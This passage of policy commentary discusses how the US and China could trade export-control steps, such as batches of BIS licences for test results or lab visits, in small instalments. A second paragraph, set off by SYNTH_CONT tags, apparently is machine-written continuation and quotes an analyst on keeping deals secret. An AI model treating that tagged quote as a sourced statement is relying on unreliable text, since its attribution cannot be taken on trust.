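These limits make large, permanent promises hard to believe, but they matter less for small promises that a president can keep on his own. BIS can approve a batch of licences within weeks, then approve the next after China provides an agreed set of test results or lets inspectors visit a laboratory. Each side then risks only one instalment. Beijing is already used to working this way, as its latest extension of the pause on the mineral ban was short.

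Even a small deal might have to be kept secret. Triolo told The Korea Times that neither side will acknowledge progress on export controls, because anything that looks like a concession is too sensitive at home. Secrecy would make it easier for the two governments to agree on an exchange, but it would also let either one deny the agreement more easily.
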